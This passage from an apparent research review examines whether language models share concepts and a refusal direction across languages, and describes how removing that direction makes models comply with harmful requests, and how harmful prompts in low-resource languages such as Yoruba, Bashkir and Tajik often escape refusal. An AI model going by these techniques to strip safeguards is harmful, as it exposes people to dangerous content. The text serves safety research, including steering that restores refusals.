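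These results are strong evidence against a separate representation for each language. Dumas and colleagues also take them as support for a language-neutral space. The results partly support this reading, because an average that belongs to no particular language was enough for both translation and definition, and nothing in the results requires a step through English. But the test was not designed to rule out such a step. If the model turned the German *Buch*, the Dutch *boek* and the Spanish *libro* into the English "book", the average would also be "book", and the translation into Chinese would still work. It might even improve, because averaging would smooth out errors in the separate conversions.

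### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby points in its middle layers, whether they are English, Chinese, computer code, images or sound. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from the separate senses.

To compare languages, they used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two versions of a sentence, then subtracted the average for sentences that did not match, because any two sentences have something in common. Translations were more similar than unmatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama-2 and Llama-3, and also for Baichuan-2, which its developers trained mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM, whose training data had no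 dominant language.

BLOOM is the most informative of the four. The logit lens showed English in the middle layers of the Llama models and Chinese in those of Baichuan-2, even when the input was English, but it showed no clearly dominant language in BLOOM. If BLOOM represents translations similarly without a pivot language, shared representations do not depend on one. However, the lens may have failed on BLOOM, since the top tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

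Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models use the shared space. They had Llama-3 continue 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts while they added the difference between its activations for "Good" and "Bad". This English vector changed the sentiment of the continuations about as well as one made from *Bueno* and *Malo* or from the Chinese equivalents. It did little harm to the text. In Spanish, the continuations had a relevance score of 0.86 with and without it.

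An experiment on sums shows that such a change can affect more than the next word. Given "4=1+", the model should write 3. The researchers added a vector, computed from English number words, that should make it write 2 instead. With the vector at its most effective strength, in more than 90 percent of 846 sums, the model wrote the smaller number and then adjusted the rest of the calculation by adding "+1", which made the sum correct. But like other transfers from English, this result does not establish what role English plays.

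### Sparse features and shared grammar

Patching copies a whole activation, which contains the concept along with everything else the model represents at that token. Examining individual neurons, the single entries of the activation, seldom isolates the concept, because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

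Sparse autoencoders offer another way to take an activation apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active, which is zero for most features on a given token. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the sum does not capture. For the French word *chats* ("cats"), the active features might be cats with strength 5, plural with strength 3 and French text with strength 2 (the numbers are invented). Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and can then change its strength without changing the others.

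In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, along with probes for grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. For each probe, they listed the 32 features that most influenced its output, then compared the lists between languages. The overlap (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) reached 50 percent. At that level, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features.

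They then removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. The average accuracy of the Llama-3 probes fell to 61 percent, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 percent, so a small set of features common to many languages accounted for most of the drop.

Grammatical gender provides better evidence against a literal English pivot than nouns like "lemon" do. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. English marks gender on pronouns but not on ordinary nouns, so the English word "table" does not preserve the fact that the French *table* is feminine. A model that reduced French to English words would lose this information, so the shared feature must represent something those words do not. The degree of sharing is less certain because Brinkmann and colleagues trained the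 autoencoders on mostly English text. They checked that the dictionaries worked on other languages, but the dictionaries may still miss features used only for a language such as Turkish or Hebrew.

The team had tested removing features only on probes, so they also intervened while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a single feature often turned a singular into a plural, or the present tense into the past, and rarely disturbed other grammatical categories. For some categories one feature was not enough, and the team often had to push features far beyond their natural values, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on a probe also had little effect on what the model wrote.

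### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Features at a single layer show what the model represents there, but not how it gets from the question to the answer. To trace the steps, researchers use a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the computation of the model's MLPs with sparse features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) explains that features in an ordinary transcoder reconstruct only their own layer's MLP output, whereas those in a cross-layer transcoder can also help reconstruct the MLP outputs of later layers.

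In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a set of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They drew attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as the model answers a particular prompt. In one case study, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

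The three graphs were very similar. Early language-specific features detected the prompt's language, for example from its opening quotation mark. Features common to all three graphs represented smallness and the request for an opposite, and led to features for largeness. Near the end, the language signal combined with largeness to produce "large", *grand* or 大. Of the 27 features the team grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

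Lindsey and colleagues tested each part by changing it in the model itself:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. In all three languages, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. They had to set the new features to six times their natural strength, although the answer began to change at about four times in each language.
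- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from English, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the early features that detect the language. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

To see how general this is, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and counted how many features were active in both versions. Translations shared many more features in the middle of the model than near its start and end, where most features were specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script. This suggests that sharing grows with model size, but comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from other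 differences in training.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the successful cases. Even in this example, the step from the request for an opposite to largeness seems to depend on a change in where the model attends, which the graphs cannot explain because they treat attention as fixed.

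### Where English remains privileged

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for largeness had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. The words in other languages depended more on additional features for producing a word in a particular language. The English quotation mark promoted the English answer mostly by suppressing features that would otherwise have suppressed it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output.

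This fits the flower example from the logit lens discussion, and it means that part of English's advantage comes from how the model turns concepts into words. The model could then fail in Yoruba even when it has represented the concept correctly, which matters for safety.

Newer studies mostly agree that representations are shared, but differ in how they describe the role of English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) applied cross-layer transcoders to models trained on different mixtures of languages. It found nearly identical representations across languages, followed by language-specific decoding in later layers, which relied partly on a small set of very frequently active language features. The paper calls this a pivot-language representation, a term that others use for translation into English. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes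 from cross-layer transcoder research that shared processing is not merely a product of English-dominated training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' internal predictions develop similarly across languages but broadly follow the English pattern, and suggests an English-centred path.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, revisits the question about the opposite of "small" with a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how an activation at a given layer affects, on average over many contexts, the words the model will write now or later. When a Claude model answered the question in Chinese, the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers swapped the vectors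 for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", and the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

The paper describes the model as in some sense thinking in English at this point. The swap shows that whatever lies along the "big" vector affects the Chinese answer, which the logit lens alone could not show. But the lens defines that vector by its average effect on the English word. A language-neutral concept of bigness would also make "big" more likely in English contexts, so the vector would contain some of that concept, and swapping it would change the answer in any language. To distinguish thinking in English from using a language-neutral concept, researchers would need to swap Chinese vectors while the model answers in English and compare the strength of the effects.

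In another of the paper's experiments, on eight short passages, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for the word "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An intervention that changes what a model reports therefore doesn't prove that the same representation controls the model's other behavior. A model's representation of harm could likewise affect its answer to "Is this request harmful?" in every language without having the same control over whether it refuses.

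### Words without close translations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from concepts that translate well. Dumas and colleagues drew theirs from a list of 200 words that can be illustrated with a picture, and they note that they did not test words like *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Brinkmann and colleagues add that shared representations may introduce bias where languages attach different connotations to the same category, and that a model trained mostly on English probably handles shared categories in an English way.

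Requests for help with a crime may be fairly easy to compare across languages, since instructions for making a bomb are much the same in all of them. Moral vocabulary is less uniform. The French word *conscience* means both "conscience" and "consciousness", and German borrowed the word *fair* from English. If averaging the activations for such a word over five languages made translation worse, it could be because the model represents the concept separately in each language, or just because the five words differ in meaning.

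A successful test would also be ambiguous, because averaging across languages keeps what they have in common and blurs the rest. Hardly anything is lost for a word like "lemon". But for "honour", the common part might be enough to produce the right translation even though the average blurs what each language associates with the word, such as family, courage or sexual conduct. A one-word translation would not reveal this loss, but the loss could change how the model judges a story about a family quarrel.

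## Moving a refusal direction from one language to another

Researchers can test whether languages share a refusal mechanism by computing a refusal direction from prompts in one language, then removing or adding it while the model responds to prompts in another. If each language had a separate mechanism, this should have little effect. Wang and colleagues found large effects in nearly every language they tested and called the refusal direction universal. The main exception was Yoruba, the language in which their models refused least. Later work on languages with similarly low refusal rates has narrowed the claim.

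### PolyRefuse

Wang and colleagues released their study in May 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They built PolyRefuse, a dataset of the same requests in 14 languages. The English requests are the ones Arditi and colleagues used, with harmful instructions from three collections of safety tests and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate these into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. For each language, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute refusal directions, and 572 other harmful prompts to test them.

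Every language has the same requests, so a difference between two languages can't come from one having more dangerous topics, but it can come from the translation. The researchers translated the test prompts back into English and scored how close their meaning was to the original, with 100 as a perfect match. Dutch scored 91, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72, so some Yoruba prompts may have lost part of their harmful meaning or become hard to understand. Translation also changed the form of some requests. In English, one prompt is an instruction to create a campaign that ridicules overweight people, but the Korean version reads more like a statement that someone is creating one.

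The researchers translated everything into English, then used WildGuard, a model that classifies answers as refusing or complying. A compliant answer isn't always harmful. For example, when Gemma-2-9B stopped refusing the Korean prompt, it designed a campaign that encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. Wang and colleagues say such cases are a fairly small fraction of the total.

Before any intervention, Gemma-2-9B complied with at most 7.9 percent of the harmful requests in every language except Yoruba, where it complied with more than half. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were less consistent. Llama complied with 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba, while Qwen complied with 23.4 percent in Korean and 74.0 percent in Yoruba.

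The researchers do not set a cut-off for calling a language safety-aligned. They highlight compliance rates above 10 percent, but Qwen exceeds this in 10 of the 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai, which they later use as examples of safety-aligned languages. In practice, the label covers every language in the dataset except Yoruba.

### Removing and adding the direction across languages

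Wang and colleagues first computed refusal directions from English prompts in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every safety-aligned language, including those with other scripts. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance also rose, from 57 to 87 percent.

They then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts in three of the models. Removing any one of these raised compliance to around 90 percent or more in the other safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. Directions from Yoruba transferred poorly in Llama and Qwen but somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

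General disruption to the model is unlikely to explain why removing the refusal direction reduces refusals. In a check on Llama in English, removing this direction nearly eliminated refusals but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing either of two other difference-in-means vectors left at least half of the refusals in place and lowered the MMLU score more.

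Adding the English refusal direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, and directions from German and Thai worked about as well. In Yoruba, compliance fell only from 58 to 28 percent.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal-related directions also transferred between English and Chinese in LLaDA-8B, a model that starts from a blanked-out answer and fills in the tokens over several passes. The sharing therefore does not seem to depend on generating text from left to right.

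These results are hard to explain if each language has its own refusal mechanism. Wang and colleagues also take them as support for the universal hypothesis over the English-centric one, because directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked as well as the English direction. This conclusion is weaker, because the model may have converted the Thai prompts into something close to English. Also, when removing any of the directions raises compliance to nearly 100 percent, the English direction cannot do noticeably better than the others.

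Removing the refusal direction does not always affect languages so evenly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested two Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had already removed. Across 12 European languages, the models gave harmful answers far less often in German than in English or Polish. Krasnodębska and colleagues counted only harmful answers, whereas Wang and colleagues counted all compliant ones, so the gap could reflect what the models wrote after they stopped refusing.

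### Nearly parallel directions and weaker clusters

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the refusal directions being approximately parallel across languages. Cosine similarities between directions from different languages were consistently high in all three models they examined.

Some of this similarity may come from the dataset. The harmful prompts come from safety tests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the two sets differ in topic and style as well as in harm, and translation carries these differences into every language. Wu and colleagues' semantic hub experiments suggest that models represent topics similarly across languages. If so, the differences in means would be fairly parallel even if refusal depended on something else. However, the removal results show that at least part of what the directions share affects refusal.

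If the directions are so similar, it is unclear why the models comply more often in some languages than in others. The researchers' answer is that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so harmful prompts in other languages produce a weaker signal along the shared direction. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. For prompt $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance from its activation to the other activations in its own group, and $b(i)$ the average distance to those in the other group. The score is

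$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i),\, b(i))}$$

and the researchers average it over all prompts. A score near 1 means two tight groups that are far apart, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

In the earlier worked example, the two harmful prompts have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and the two harmless prompts have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1). The first harmful prompt is 2.83 from the other harmful one and an average of 3.86 from the harmless ones, so its score is (3.86 − 2.83)/3.86, or 0.27. The average score over all four prompts is only 0.44, even though a simple cut-off classifies them perfectly.

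The silhouette score is lower than one might expect because it reflects all variation within a group, including variation unrelated to harm. Suppose the activations have a third entry for prompt length, which is 0 for one prompt in each group and 10 for the other. The average silhouette score drops to −0.21, but the harmfulness scores don't change because the harmfulness direction is 0 in the third entry. A low silhouette score therefore doesn't show that the model distinguishes poorly between harmful and harmless prompts.

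For five of the languages, the scores and the compliance rates before any intervention were as follows:

| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: silhouette | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: compliance | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: silhouette | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
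| Gemma-2-9B: compliance | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B: silhouette | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues point out that English has the highest score in every model. The explanation fits Gemma well, since the languages with weaker clusters are also less safe. In Llama and Qwen, it fails for Yoruba, the language that most needs explaining. Yoruba has the second-highest score in both models, above German, but Llama complies with harmful requests in Yoruba more than 20 times as often as in German.

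The researchers suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. This is possible, since tight groups can score well even when they are close together. But if compactness can raise the score this much, the score is also an unreliable measure of separation for the other languages. A better measure would be the distance between the two groups along the refusal direction, compared with the distance in English.

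### Which prompts the directions come from

The near-parallel directions are also partly a product of the filter that removed harmful prompts the model was not inclined to refuse. The researchers judged this from the first token of the model's answer. In each language, they collected a set $R$ of tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "I" in English and *Ich* in German. With $p_t$ as the probability of token $t$, the refusal score of a prompt is

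$$\log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

The score is zero when the refusal tokens have half of the total probability. The researchers dropped prompts with negative scores. If the refusal tokens have 80 percent, the score is log 4, or about 1.4, and the prompt is kept. The filter is rough because the refusal token "I" can also begin a helpful answer. Llama's refusal token for Yoruba was also "I", which may mean that the model often refused Yoruba requests in English.

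The filter removes harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse, so it removes few in a language where the model nearly always refuses and many where it rarely does. Suppose harmless prompts average 2.8 along some direction in both English and a second language. In English, the model refuses nearly all harmful prompts, and they average 7.8. In the second language, it refuses only a fifth of them. The refused prompts also average 7.8, but the rest average 3.0, so the mean for all harmful prompts is 3.96, only 1.16 above the harmless mean. After filtering, the gap is 5.0, the same as in English.

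Using only harmful prompts that the model refuses makes sense if the aim is to find what controls refusal, since a difference in means over all harmful Yoruba prompts would mostly describe prompts that the model answers. But with this selection, parallel directions show only that when the model refuses in different languages, its activations differ from those for harmless prompts in similar ways. The explanation based on weak separation also requires that the harmful prompts the model answers have moved in the same direction by a smaller amount, and parallel directions don't show this.

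Wang and colleagues tested this more directly in another experiment. They took harmful prompts that a model had answered and others that it had refused, and computed the difference between their mean activations. When they subtracted this vector from the activations of the answered prompts, the models refused at least 75 percent of them. Answered and refused prompts therefore differ in a way that affects the outcome, but the difference could lie in how strongly the model represents the harm or in a later step that triggers the refusal. The researchers acknowledge that the refusal direction may come after the model has identified a request as harmful, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that the directions for harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular in another multilingual model. The experiment covered German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese, but not Yoruba.

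### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only badly protected language in the dataset, so it might have been a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia with about 1 million native speakers, and Tajik is an Iranian language close to Farsi. On a common scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Polish is in class 4, Thai and Belarusian in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1.

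Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Ivanova calls Belarusian partially aligned and Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik strongly misaligned. Wang and colleagues would probably have counted Belarusian as safety-aligned, because they counted Japanese and Korean that way even though Llama complied in those languages at least as often as this model did in Belarusian.

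Ivanova computed a refusal direction from each of English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, removed each one in turn, and measured compliance in all four languages. Removing the English or Belarusian direction raised compliance to about 90 percent or more in every language. Compliance in English was only 6 percent after she removed the Bashkir direction and 33 percent after she removed the Tajik direction. In Bashkir and Tajik, compliance was already about as high or higher before she removed anything, so the 72 to 92 percent she measured there after removing either of these two directions doesn't show that the removal worked.

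To correct for this, Ivanova calculated a normalised effect. If $c_{\text{before}}$ and $c_{\text{after}}$ are the compliance rates before and after removal, the effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

The denominator is the headroom, which is the share of requests that the model still refused and that removal could therefore change. A value of 1 means the model stopped refusing altogether, 0 means no change, and a negative value means it refused more often.

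Removing the Belarusian refusal direction raised compliance from 0.879 to 0.895 in Bashkir and from 0.049 to 0.932 in English. Dividing each increase by the largest increase possible gives a normalised effect of 0.13 in Bashkir (0.016/0.121) and 0.93 in English (0.883/0.951). Removing the direction therefore eliminated most refusals in English but only about an eighth of those in Bashkir.

The Bashkir value is much less certain than the English one, because dividing by a small headroom also magnifies errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Bashkir compliance rate after removal runs from 0.869 to 0.921, which gives normalised effects from −0.08 to 0.35. The English interval, from 0.911 to 0.951, is nearly as wide but gives effects from 0.91 to 0.95. These ranges treat the rate before removal as exact. If the true Bashkir rate before removal were 0.899 instead of 0.879, the estimated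 effect would be slightly negative. Headroom is even smaller in Tajik, where the model refused only about 46 of the 572 requests, so each changed answer moves the normalised effect by 0.02.

The table gives the effect for every pair of languages, calculated from Ivanova's compliance rates and rounded to one decimal place because of this noise.

| Direction computed from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
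|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Ivanova's figures don't quite support her conclusion that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably change refusals in any of the languages tested. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25 to 72 percent, a normalised effect of 0.63. This is larger than the effect of the Belarusian direction in Tajik (0.56), which she counts as successful transfer. Noise can't explain the result, because compliance in Belarusian had a lot of room to rise and the confidence interval for the 72 percent figure runs from 68 to 76. The Tajik direction therefore captures something that affects refusal, even though removing it changes nothing in Tajik.

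The value of −1.3 for Bashkir looks extreme because the formula divides a fall of 16 percentage points by a headroom of 12. The fall is too large to be sampling noise. Removing the supposed refusal direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, the language from which Ivanova had computed it. The removal may have made the model worse at Bashkir, so that it failed to answer more often, but this can't be confirmed from the compliance rates.

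The English direction worked better than the others in every language. In Belarusian, it even worked slightly better than the Belarusian direction (99.8 percent compliance compared with 95.5 percent). The English-centric hypothesis predicts this pattern, which Wang and colleagues could not have seen because nearly all their results were at the ceiling. But the English direction may work better just because it is a cleaner estimate. Schut and colleagues' topic vectors have the same ambiguity, but it is worse here. If Ivanova kept the original filter, the Bashkir and Tajik directions come from the few harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, and these may be unusual in other ways.

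Computing the English direction from the same number of prompts as the Tajik one, with equally weak refusal scores, could distinguish these explanations. If this degraded English direction also failed to transfer, the asymmetry would provide little evidence about how the model represents refusal in Tajik.

Ivanova's geometric results fit Wang and colleagues' explanation better. The Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, while the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged. Silhouette scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir, almost exactly in order of safety. However, Yoruba had the second-highest score in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and a very low one in this model, so the measure may depend heavily on the model.

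The similarity between two languages' refusal directions depends on the layer where it is measured. At the layer Ivanova used for the main comparison, the Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of −0.01 with the English one, but the similarity peaked at a deeper layer. For Tajik, it peaked earlier. Comparing directions at a single layer could therefore make them look less alike than they are.

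All of these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters and rely on machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, but she doesn't have native proficiency in any of the three new languages. She is least confident about the Bashkir translations, and garbled prompts could have produced both the high compliance and the noisy direction she found for that language.

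### Adding the direction where the model rarely refuses

For languages like Tajik, adding a refusal direction is a more informative test than removing one, because the model already complies with most prompts and there are few refusals to remove. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik.

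She describes the effect in Bashkir and Tajik as partial, and about two-fifths of harmful requests still got an answer. But compliance in Tajik fell by 49 percentage points, twice as much as in Belarusian. Relative to the starting rate, it fell by 96 percent in Belarusian and by 53 percent in both Bashkir and Tajik. In Wang and colleagues' result for Yoruba in Gemma, compliance also fell by about half, from 58 to 28 percent. The later layers can evidently turn an English refusal signal into a refusal of a Tajik request, at least about half the time.

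This doesn't show that the model recognised those requests as harmful, because adding the direction strongly enough could make it refuse anything. Both studies tested the added direction only on harmful requests. Faruna (2026) also tested harmless ones in a small single-author study, *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*. Faruna strengthened the English direction in four models while they answered requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. Refusals of harmful requests rose in all four languages. In Mistral-7B, they rose by 75 percentage points in Igala, and the model refused only 6 percent of harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B, the increase was even larger, but the model also refused nearly every harmless request.

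Many of the new refusals expressed uncertainty about the language rather than concern about harm. Faruna read a sample of the answers and found this in most of those from the smaller models. Llama-3.1-70B did better, as 92 percent of its flagged Yoruba answers in the sample were harm-related refusals, but there is no count of the harmless requests it refused.

Faruna also reports that strengthening the English direction made the models refuse less often in Arabic, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that Arabic behaves like other safety-aligned languages. Even without steering, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused about 84 percent of harmful Arabic requests, while Faruna reports 11 percent. The two studies must have used very different prompts or counted refusals differently. Some of Faruna's other figures are also inconsistent. For Igbo in Llama-3-8B, adding the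 reported increase to the rate without steering gives a refusal rate of 110 percent. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, but the collapse on harmless requests is worth testing for in other studies.

### What "universal" can mean

The best-supported claim is that in languages where a model refuses most harmful requests, its refusals depend on a direction that it also uses in other languages, whatever their script or family. This holds in several families of models, and there are signs of it in poorly protected languages too. Removing the English direction eliminated about 80 percent of the few refusals that models gave in Bashkir and 90 percent of those in Tajik. These percentages rest on small numbers, but they suggest that refusals in these languages rely on the same mechanism as in English.

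Researchers may not be able to find the direction from every language. Directions computed from Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik transferred poorly or unevenly, though it is unclear how much of this is because models represent refusal differently in those languages and how much is because there were too few refusals to average. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found that directions for harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa and Amharic were in most cases nearly unrelated to the English one, which is evidence against a fully universal direction.

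A model can be less safe in some languages than in others even if they share a refusal direction. Removing that direction would suppress refusals in all of them, but it would not show how well the model detects harmful requests in each one. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, can share a refusal mechanism between English and Tajik and still comply with 92 percent of harmful requests in Tajik.

The claim also covers only harmful requests. Joad and colleagues found that, in English, removing the direction for safety refusals leaves many refusals on other grounds in place. Nobody has shown that these other refusals share a direction across languages.

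These experiments leave two possible explanations for why a model answers harmful requests in Tajik. The model may not represent the requests as harmful, or it may do so without activating the refusal direction. In the first case, adding the English direction would make it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. In the second, a fix could use the model's existing distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues, who extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, found signs of the second in several languages where models often comply with harmful requests. They looked for harmfulness in the activations rather than inferring it from whether the model refused.

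## Reading harm from activations when the model does not refuse

When a model complies with a harmful request in Swahili, its answer doesn't show whether it represented the request as harmful. Two papers from 2026 examined activations to find out, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In June, Aziz and colleagues concluded that models represent the harm but do not refuse. In August, Oppong and colleagues reported that harmful prompts in four African languages produce little activation along the English refusal direction. The studies share two languages and two models, which allows a direct comparison.

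### Refusals fall while the harm stays readable

Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate to extend Wang and colleagues' PolyRefuse dataset to 23 languages. They gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each answer as a refusal or not. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models refused.

| | High-resource (10 languages) | Medium-resource (7) | Low-resource (6) |
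|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused about 10 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so in most cases a refusal was still a response to harm. The exception was Qwen in Amharic, which refused 4.4 percent of harmful requests and 5.4 percent of harmless ones.

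The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together, using activations at the last token of the prompt. To choose a layer, they computed a direction at each one, removed it while the model ran, and kept the layer where removing it reduced refusals most. This was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15 percent in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal.

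This direction was computed without low-resource prompts, yet it separated harmful low-resource prompts from harmless ones well. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance for all, including some in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. However, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. If a model refuses only when the score passes a roughly fixed threshold, fewer harmful prompts in low-resource languages would reach it.

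Steering results for Qwen fit this explanation. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals, but low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones to reach their highest refusal rate.

### Resetting the threshold

If the only problem is that the scores are too low, a classifier with a lower threshold should find the harmful prompts. Aziz and colleagues built such a classifier from the high-resource data, using ten directions instead of one, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, and removed the direction when it labelled a prompt harmless.

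They measured selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero. Their method averaged 54.5 across the six low-resource languages and three models. They also adapted two existing steering methods to the same data. CAST, which steers when a prompt's activation is similar enough to a learned vector, reached 33.6. AdaSteer, which varies the strength of steering from prompt to prompt, reached only 6.8 because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

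The unmodified models already had a selectivity of 34.0, so CAST gained nothing on average, while the new method gained about 20 points. The new method barely changed the models' scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

The adjustment mattered most in Llama. With a classifier fitted only to high-resource data, Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0, probably because the classifier misclassified many harmful low-resource prompts as harmless, and removing the direction then suppressed refusals that Llama would otherwise have made. In Khmer, for instance, refusals of harmful requests dropped from 45 to 25 percent. After the adjustment, Llama's selectivity rose to 41.5.

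In this set-up, the classifier rather than the model identifies which prompts are harmful. The set-up's success shows that the activations contain enough information to sort these prompts, and that the added direction can trigger a refusal. As with any probe, the classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses this information.

The method also works on requests that native speakers wrote or edited. IndoSafety contains harmful requests of this kind, many of which began as machine translations, in two registers of Indonesian and in Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Steering raised the refusal rate on these requests from 6 to 68 percent in Qwen, from 15 to 89 percent in Gemma and from 16 to 60 percent in Llama. The classifier missed only about 5 percent of the requests, and the misses were concentrated in less blatant categories, such as leaks of private data and misleading information.

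### Requests that steering did not repair

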